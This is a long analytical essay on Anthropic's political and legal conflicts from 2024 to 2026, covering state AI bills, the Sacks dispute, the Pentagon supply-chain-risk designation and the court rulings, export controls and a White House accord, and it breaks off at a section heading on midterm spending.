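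Anthropic replies that it has given up revenue for the same cause. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies anywhere that are majority-owned by firms headquartered in China or other restricted countries. Chhabra told senators that the company had put national security "ahead of our near-term profit interest", and in February 2026 Amodei estimated the lost revenue at several hundred million dollars.

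That is good evidence that Anthropic means what it says about China, but it only partly answers the charge. Anthropic loses money by turning away Chinese customers, but Nvidia bears the cost of chip controls. In the same testimony, Chhabra asked Congress and the administration to consider restricting Chinese companies' access to advanced models across the whole industry, which would take those customers away from OpenAI and Google too. Restricting access also makes distillation harder, which protects Anthropic's products from imitation. A company that sincerely believed the security argument would make all of these requests, but so would one that only wanted to weaken its competitors, so the requests can't settle the question of motive.

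Anthropic's willingness to offend its business partners is more telling. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two weeks later, Chhabra asked the Senate to block sales of a chip that Nvidia badly wanted to sell. The policy also predates Anthropic, which didn't exist when the first Trump administration began restricting technology sales to Huawei, and Banks's and Warren's support for controls doesn't depend on Claude's sales. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to check its factual claims, some of which came from Trump's own officials, but not a reason to think the policy is wrong.

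Roger Pielke Jr.'s objection to stealth advocacy, in which an advocate presents a preference as neutral science, does not fit this case well. Chhabra testified under the company's name, asked for specific laws, and was frank about China's advantages in electricity, talent and manufacturing, which do not obviously help the case for controls. But the testimony contained no estimate of what the controls cost American chipmakers, so a senator weighing the policy would have had to get that from Nvidia.

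## AI labs and state regulation, 2024–2026

Chip exports are plainly a federal matter, but it is less clear who should regulate AI models. Congress had passed no law on the dangers of advanced models by 2024, so California, where most of the leading American labs are based, tried to write one. Democrats run the state, so any company that supported a California bill risked looking like their ally.

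### SB 1047 and the labs

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a size no known model had reached. Developers would have had to write a "safety and security protocol", a plan for testing a model and preventing catastrophes such as mass deaths or more than $500 million in damage. The July version required "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause such a catastrophe. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have written guidance, and the state could have sued for large penalties before any harm had occurred.

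Most of the large companies objected. Google predicted that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Meta's complaint that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". OpenAI (2024) told Wiener on August 21 that rules for the most advanced models should come from the federal government, because it had the expertise on weapons, rather than from a "patchwork of state laws". It cited President Biden's executive order on AI and two California Democrats who opposed the bill, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren.

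Anthropic took a middle position. On July 23 Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it "does not support SB 1047 in its current form". It wanted the state to hold companies liable when poor precautions contributed to a catastrophe, rather than prescribe precautions in advance, because nobody yet knew which ones worked. It promised its support if legislators made all of its amendments, but said it "may or may not support the bill" if they made only some.

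The amended bill included some of the changes Anthropic had requested. Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reports that developers now had to take only "reasonable care", and quotes Wiener as saying he believed the changes addressed Anthropic's core concerns. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the amended bill, as described by Anthropic and Fortune (2024).

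| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | The bill in late August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Done, but another state agency took over some of its powers and could set binding rules for auditors |
| Allow lawsuits before any harm only over missing or false safety plans, or an imminent catastrophe | Partly done; the attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm |
| Let courts weigh the quality of a company's plan after a catastrophe | Done |
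| Remove criminal penalties | Done, with civil penalties instead |
| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report an incident | Not done |
| Narrow the protections for whistleblowers | Not done |
| Drop the duty of cloud companies to identify large customers | Not done |

On August 21 Anthropic (2024) sent Governor Gavin Newsom a letter signed by Amodei. The company believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added, "we are not certain of this". The letter listed arguments on both sides and did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. Supporters could reasonably read it as an endorsement and opponents as a hedge.

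### Democrats against a Democratic bill

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. By then eight California Democrats in the US House had written to Newsom to object. Two of them, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote again after the bill was amended, this time to the Assembly speaker. They argued that the science of testing AI was too undeveloped to support such a restrictive law, and that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models for others to download and build on.

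Supporters of the bill said that only a few large companies would have to comply. Lofgren and Eshoo warned that those companies could "influence regulatory processes to protect their power." They said they had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, but that states should defer to Congress on this subject. Fourteen months later, a Trump adviser attacked Anthropic with much the same arguments about regulatory capture (the shaping of rules to suit the companies they govern) and state-by-state regulation, so neither argument was exclusive to Republicans.

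Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In a message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. Wiener's office replied that the governor faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". Democrats led both sides, so a lab could take either position that year without helping a party.

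### The failed moratorium and SB 53

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws for ten years through a provision in President Trump's main budget bill. Anthropic publicly opposed the provision because it offered no federal rules in their place, and the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Republican senators probably supported state regulation less than the vote suggests, since within months the administration returned to the idea of blocking state laws.

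Wiener then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, following a report by experts whom Newsom had convened after the veto. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and apply national and international standards. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, although, like the vetoed bill, it applied mainly to the biggest developers.

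SB 53 left out the mandatory audits and liability rules of SB 1047. Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill would write into law the safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. Even so, Anthropic was the only major lab to support it, according to Nolan's (2025) *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

### The dispute with David Sacks

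In an October 2025 essay, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described AI as a "real and mysterious creature" and urged companies to be open about what they were building. On October 14 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

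Six days later Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. He wrote that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic and who had backed SB 1047 in 2024, added "Indeed." Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said the AI safety lobby had traditionally been allied with the left and was using California to make law for the whole country.

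Hoffman said his venture firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic, but Greylock is one investor among many, and he praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI in the same post. Anthropic's ties to Democratic officials are better evidence. Chhabra had served on Biden's National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly had run the AI Safety Institute under Biden before joining the company. Amodei had also likened Trump to a "feudal warlord".

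Anthropic has since announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar will be its first chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar served in the Obama administration and co-led the expert group whose report preceded SB 53. Nothing suggests that Anthropic offered him the job in return for the report, but a critic of the company would be right to mention the connection.

Amodei said that Anthropic had also hired Republicans, though he named none, and that its advisory council included senior officials from Trump's first administration. One is Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defense secretary. Occasional advisers have less say in a company's policy than the people who write it, so Sacks was probably right that Anthropic's personnel leaned Democratic.

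Sacks had a weaker case for linking this to SB 53. The law concerns catastrophic risks, and its main duties have nothing to do with the political opinions in a model's output, so it is hard to see how it could bring in "woke AI". It also could not do much direct harm to startups, because its main duties start at $500 million in revenue.

A narrower version of the capture charge is more plausible. Anthropic already published a safety plan, so SB 53 required little change from it, while rivals without one had to catch up. Amodei had complained to Newsom in 2024 that some companies had not adopted such plans. He may have wanted this for the public's sake, but his company also stood to gain. 404 Media thought the accusation would have been more compelling from someone other than Sacks and Musk, who had a better way to shape AI policy in their own interest by working for the president.

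### "Policy over politics"

Amodei (2025) replied on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, writing that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics". Most of the statement was evidence that Anthropic and the administration got along.

Amodei mentioned a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Pentagon, the sale of Claude to federal agencies for $1, and its use on classified networks. Anthropic had praised Trump's AI Action Plan and joined White House pledges on health care and education, and Amodei had met Trump at an energy summit. The praise is on the record, and Sacks had pointed to the government's approval of Claude as proof that he was not targeting the company. This record is a good answer to Sacks's claim that Anthropic had set itself up as a foe of the administration, although the contracts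 show only that the government was a customer.

Amodei's account of the disagreements was less complete. He described the moratorium as "a single proposed amendment" that both parties had voted down. He warned against filling Chinese data centers with American chips and cited two Republican senators who agreed, Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley. He did not mention that the Trump administration had reopened some chip sales to China that summer.

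Some critics claimed that Claude was unusually biased. Amodei cited a January 2025 study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found Claude Sonnet 3.5 less politically biased than models from most major competitors. This study was his best evidence, because conservative researchers had little reason to favor Anthropic. He also cited a Stanford study in which users rated many other companies' models as more biased.

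Both studies compare models with one another, so they are enough to answer the charge that Claude was worse than the rest, but not a charge that all the models lean left. Both also predate Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic was selling by October, and for that model Amodei relied on the company's own tests. He conceded that no model is "fully politically balanced in every reply".

Amodei opened and closed his statement by quoting Vice President JD Vance, and he named no Democrat. 404 Media called this groveling. A list of agreements with the party in power is not evidence of nonpartisanship, since a company that sided with every new government could write one too. Appealing to the party in power is also common practice. OpenAI did much the same in August 2024, when it cited Biden's executive order and prominent Democrats in a letter to a Democratic legislator.

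The positions that Amodei's statement kept are better evidence of nonpartisanship. It defended both SB 53 and chip controls when dropping either would have pleased the White House. Unlike its filings on chips, Anthropic's record on state regulation also covers both parties, because in July 2024, while Biden was president, it publicly refused to support a Democrat's bill. Its preference about who should regulate did not change much. In 2024 Amodei told Newsom that catastrophic risks "might be best handled at the federal level", but that he doubted Congress would act in time. In 2025 he gave the same doubt as his reason for supporting SB 53.

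### Preemption and the "DMV for AI"

The administration revived preemption in December 2025 with an executive order against state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase such laws and has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since the order. States still passed new laws. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, also in December, on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. When one of its sponsors, Alex Bores, later ran for Congress, the AI industry spent heavily against him. Illinois passed SB 315.

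On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits of the largest labs. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July.

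Preemption now divided the parties more than SB 1047 had. In August, the argument between Sacks and Amodei resumed. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast Sacks co-hosts that Amodei had reportedly predicted Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks, who had left the White House by then, repeated the charge of regulatory capture.

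*David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) recounts the exchange that followed. Amodei wrote on X that people in Silicon Valley assume regulation protects big companies and people elsewhere assume it restrains them, but that its effect depends on the rule. He said Anthropic had tried hard to propose rules that slowed down the leading labs and gave smaller competitors an advantage, for example by exempting companies with little revenue. Sacks replied that any AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driver's licenses. He argued that models would wait in line for approval while China's developers went ahead.

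Kahn mostly sided with Amodei, pointing out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. That is a fair reply to the claim that regulation kills competition, but a weaker one to the complaint about delay, because a lab might need approval for every new model, while a restaurant does not need it for every new dish.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that had escaped its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. Independent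 evaluators would register with the department and check the labs, which could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would also preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. The preempted laws would include SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

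The angriest critics wanted stricter rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would set standards for evaluators. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft required judges to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on the market. He thought the bill would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. Hashim did consider the draft's provisions on security and on models that escape containment better than FRONTIER's.

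Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, also criticizes Anthropic for opposing SB 1047 and then endorsing the "far weaker" SB 53. Lansing leaves out Anthropic's second letter, in which the company said the amended SB 1047 was probably worth having. Lansing is shocked by the threshold of 50 deaths, but Stanciuc notes that it mirrors California's laws. The general complaint still holds, since Anthropic gave its warmest support to the bill that required it to do little more than it already did. The complaint applies more strongly to the labs that opposed SB 1047 and did not back SB 53 either.

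One explanation for the draft is that Anthropic feared the government. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks the company worried more about officials enforcing rules against it than about whether they could enforce rules on everyone. That month, Anthropic warned investors in the filing for its stock market listing that its positions on regulation could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action."

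But Anthropic wanted to limit the government's power to act before harm occurs long before it fell out with Trump. In July 2024 it asked California to confine such action mostly to missing or dishonest safety plans and "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety", which is close to the 2026 wording. That it asked a Democratic state and a Republican Congress for similar limits suggests its position was consistent.

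The 2024 letters also support Anthropic's critics. Amodei told Newsom that stricter, more prescriptive rules could make sense in "as little as 2-3 years", once the industry knew what worked. Two years later, Anthropic's draft would have removed the states' laws without giving the Commerce Department power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Only another act of Congress could then have tightened the rules, which is hard to defend for a company that says AI is advancing too fast for Congress to keep up.

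Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections.

The next Congress will have more Democrats. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. If Anthropic still wants federal preemption, it will have to ask congressional Democrats to override laws that fellow Democrats wrote in California, New York and Illinois.

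## Government penalties against Anthropic in 2026

Through the end of 2025, the Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic was limited to posts and statements, such as David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. In 2026 the government imposed penalties. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's models, the Pentagon labeled the company a security threat, and the Commerce Department put Anthropic's newest models under export controls. By the end of September Anthropic had joined a White House accord on AI but was still suing the Pentagon.

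### The demand for "any lawful use"

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, under President Joe Biden. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed more than its commercial terms did, including offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither monitor nor stop the military's use of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out undisputed facts.

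The Trump administration at first kept the limits in its July 2025 agreement with Anthropic. That fall, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, extended the demand to the whole industry with a memo requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. The requirement appeared under a heading that included the words "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

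Amodei defended the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks. He wrote that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible "that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The claim about weapons is a technical judgment about Anthropic's own product, and a supplier deserves a hearing on that. But it is a political opinion that the law is out of date, and an elected government can fairly say that Congress should settle it.

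Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and Hegseth said publicly that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". When the two met on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude.

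If it refused, he said, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

### Trump's order and the supply chain label

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted that a "radical left, woke company" would not dictate how the military fights, and called Anthropic's people "Leftwing nut jobs". He directed every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out.

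A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. Fortune's *Judge* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic.

A supply chain risk designation bars a supplier as a security threat. Congress wrote the relevant laws mainly to guard against sabotage and hacking, and Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation of Anthropic unprecedented. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3 under two statutes.

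The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies had already begun dropping Claude. More than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and the company estimated that the penalties, if they lasted, would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Yet on the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

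### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's argument begins with democratic control. Congress decides what the military may lawfully do, and the president and his appointees decide how to do it. An unelected company that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision for itself. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier of critical technology that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

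Officials also gave practical reasons for distrusting Anthropic. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to their limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts in the court record, the operation was the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

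The government's lawyers added that AI models are too "opaque" to inspect the way the Pentagon inspects hardware, so the Pentagon has to trust whoever trains the next version.

These are good reasons to buy from another company, but they do not obviously justify barring Anthropic from unrelated business with every defense contractor, or from agencies with no military role. The best counterargument is that contractors build Claude into products they sell to the Pentagon, so ending the direct agreement would not have removed it from military systems. But Michael's four-page memo, the only risk analysis behind the designation, did not mention this problem.

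### Judge Lin's injunction and judgment

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because challenges under one of the statutes Hegseth had used must go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The other case went to Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco appointed by Biden. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily suspended Trump's directive, Hegseth's announcement and one of the two designations. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, without a trial because the two sides did not dispute the essential facts.

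Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. A company claiming retaliation has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same even without the speech.

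The government argued that a dispute over contract terms is not speech. Lin replied that Amodei had argued publicly about how far governments should go in using AI, a matter of public concern. The government did not deny that the penalties would deter others from speaking, so Anthropic's claim depended on the government's motive.

Lin's finding on motive rested partly on what officials wrote. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in a memo that the company's risk level had risen in part because it behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also considered the timing, since the penalties came a day after Amodei's announcement and there was no recorded concern about supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

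She then compared the stated fear of sabotage with the government's behavior. Hegseth had considered declaring Claude essential to national security three days before he declared Anthropic a threat. The day after the designation, Michael thought a contract was close. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering to defend computer networks. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using it, according to news reports.

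In one of her weaker inferences, she read Trump's and Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic had tried to "strong-arm" the military as being about public pressure. But in his post, Trump accused the company of trying to force the Pentagon to "obey their Terms of Service", which sounds like a complaint about the contract.

Michael's memo is harder to explain away, because a risk assessment has no obvious reason to count press coverage as a risk. But hostility in the press was only one of four developments the memo listed as having raised the danger. The others were Anthropic's contract terms, its alleged demand for a role in approving operations, and its question about the raid.

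The government said it would have made the same assessment if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this, partly because the government's lawyers now said they feared secret tampering whatever the contract said, so accepting the terms would not have spared the company. But on February 24, Hegseth had offered to drop the threat if Anthropic signed. His offer suggests that the contract mattered more than Lin concluded. It also undermines the security explanation, since a company willing to sabotage the military's software would be unlikely to stop because it had signed a clause.

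Lin also ruled that the penalties violated Anthropic's right to due process because the company had received no notice or chance to respond beforehand. The statute in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage. She also found that Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written the risk assessment that Pentagon rules required from the under secretary for intelligence. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. It also stopped claiming that the company could switch Claude off during an operation, which Anthropic had shown to be impossible.

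Under Lin's order, the Pentagon may stop using Claude, give the work to another company, or lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic, but it may not punish the company for criticizing it. Lin also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none.

### The Washington case

By contrast, a three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". On September 25 the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one.

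| | Lin's judgment, August 27 | D.C. Circuit ruling, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 law on Pentagon procurement | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What makes a supplier a risk | Possible sabotage or subversion | Possible manipulation of a product, whatever the motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
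| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Harmless, since Anthropic had a hearing afterward |
| Result | Set aside the designation and the wider bans | Left the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude in force |

Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, formed the majority. Katsas wrote that they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever.

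On speech, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for advocating AI regulation. This fits the company's history, since it had campaigned for regulation for years while the Pentagon was buying Claude. But the holding does not fully address Michael's memo, which complained about how Anthropic had handled the dispute in the press.

Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by the Republican president George H. W. Bush, dissented. She thought that the statute's verbs, such as "sabotage", implied deception, and that Congress never meant the statute to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

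CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling turns a protection against foreign espionage into a way to pressure contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, had joined a brief for Anthropic, but its concern is reasonable. Software companies routinely limit how customers may use their products, and under the majority's reading, a supplier could count as a security risk for enforcing those limits.

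The two rulings can both stand because they apply different laws, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the law she applied. Anthropic can therefore sell to civilian agencies and deal with defense contractors on other work, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was apparently still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government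 had appealed the March injunction, and both sides had put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 12, while both cases were pending, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It lifted the order on June 30, and the models returned the next day.

The security argument for such an order is that a model able to find weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders, and the attackers would likely include foreign governments. Anthropic had itself treated its strongest models as hazardous. It briefed senior officials on Mythos before anyone outside the company could use it, and launched it in April through a project for defensive cybersecurity. The government could reasonably want some say over who else received such models.

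This exposed Anthropic to the charge that it had invited the order. It had warned for years that advanced AI, including its own, could be dangerous, and it had lobbied for controls on chips and on Chinese companies' access to advanced models. It therefore had little reason to be surprised when an official acted on its advice.

Anthropic's defenders can answer that it had asked for general rules covering every lab, with published thresholds. An order against one company's models, which the government lifted 18 days later, gives other labs little idea what they may release. It may also discourage them from disclosing dangers. Both points are sound, though a government that suddenly learns of a dangerous model may not have time to write a general rule first. The critics are right that Anthropic helped make the case for the tool, but wrong that it asked for this use of it.

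*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, reported that OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model that summer at the government's request. Officials therefore had security concerns about both companies, so the June order is less likely to have been simply a continuation of the Pentagon dispute. But the government did not give OpenAI an order as it did Anthropic, perhaps because OpenAI had not yet released its model widely or had better relations with the officials involved.

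Trump had also issued an executive order in June that proposed giving the government early access to leading models. The order described the arrangement as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's analysis argues that it was a licensing system in practice because the Commerce Department could force a withdrawal.

### The White House accord

Relations with the White House had begun to improve in the spring. On April 17, three weeks after Lin's injunction, Amodei and senior officials held talks about Mythos that Anthropic called "productive and constructive". But Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reports that Michael publicly reaffirmed the Pentagon's supply chain risk label in early September, a week after Lin had set aside one of the two designations.

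On September 29, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

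Joining required little of Anthropic, since it already favored outside audits. It did not drop its lawsuit in return, and two weeks later it asked for the rehearing. The government did not drop the label either, so Anthropic was a White House partner on AI safety and, according to the Pentagon, a risk to national security. This suggests the administration never had a single policy toward the company.

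### Partisanship, contract or security

A contract dispute best explains how the conflict began. Hegseth's memo applied to every AI supplier, and Anthropic had criticized the administration's chip policy for months without losing its Pentagon agreement. Even the D.C. Circuit, in an April order that Henderson joined, said Anthropic's refusal prompted the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

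The government's response went further than a contract dispute would normally require. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms normally buys elsewhere, and Anthropic had offered to help with the switch. Instead, the president cut the company off from agencies that had no part in the dispute, and Hegseth tried to cut it off from private firms.

Security concerns explain the June order better than they explain the supply chain label. A government worried about security might do roughly what this one did, which was to restrict powerful models for a short time and make a request to a competitor. But officials who believed Anthropic might poison its software would not have kept negotiating to buy more of it.

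A partisan motive fits Trump's language, and Anthropic's reputation for Democratic ties made that language easy to use. In a February 27 internal memo, which The Information later published, Amodei told employees that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. But the same administration had given Anthropic its Pentagon agreement and was willing to renew the relationship if the company dropped two clauses. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic as a critic, which is different from punishing it for Democratic ties. Richard Nixon similarly dismissed science advisers he had appointed himself.

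Anthropic's conduct on this issue was fairly nonpartisan. It kept the same two limits under Biden and Trump and gave the same reasons in private as in public. But nothing in Lin's account suggests that Biden's Pentagon ever asked Anthropic to drop the limits, so it is unclear whether the company would have defied a Democratic president as publicly.

Anthropic also had broad support in court. The Clearinghouse docket lists briefs for Anthropic from the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, former service secretaries, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Dean Ball, who had worked on Trump's AI Action Plan in the White House, also signed a brief. Thayer's is the only outside brief for the government.

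None of this protected Anthropic from being accused of disloyalty. But the company had a better remedy than Edward Condon or J. Robert Oppenheimer did, because it could make the government produce its evidence in open court.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI does not show how much politics mattered. OpenAI's chief executive had donated to Trump's inauguration, and OpenAI received a Pentagon deal on the day Anthropic lost its own. But OpenAI had also agreed to terms with the Pentagon, and that alone could explain the difference. Isolating the effect of politics would require a company with strong Republican ties that also refused the Pentagon's clause, but Hegseth told Anthropic in February that no other supplier had raised the issue.

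## Spending by AI groups in the 2026 midterm elections

In the year Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court, it gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and its employees gave more than $3 million to committees that buy election advertising. A rival network, whose donors included OpenAI's president, spent tens of millions of dollars to elect candidates who wanted lighter rules. Each network backed both Democrats and Republicans.

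### Two networks with the same design

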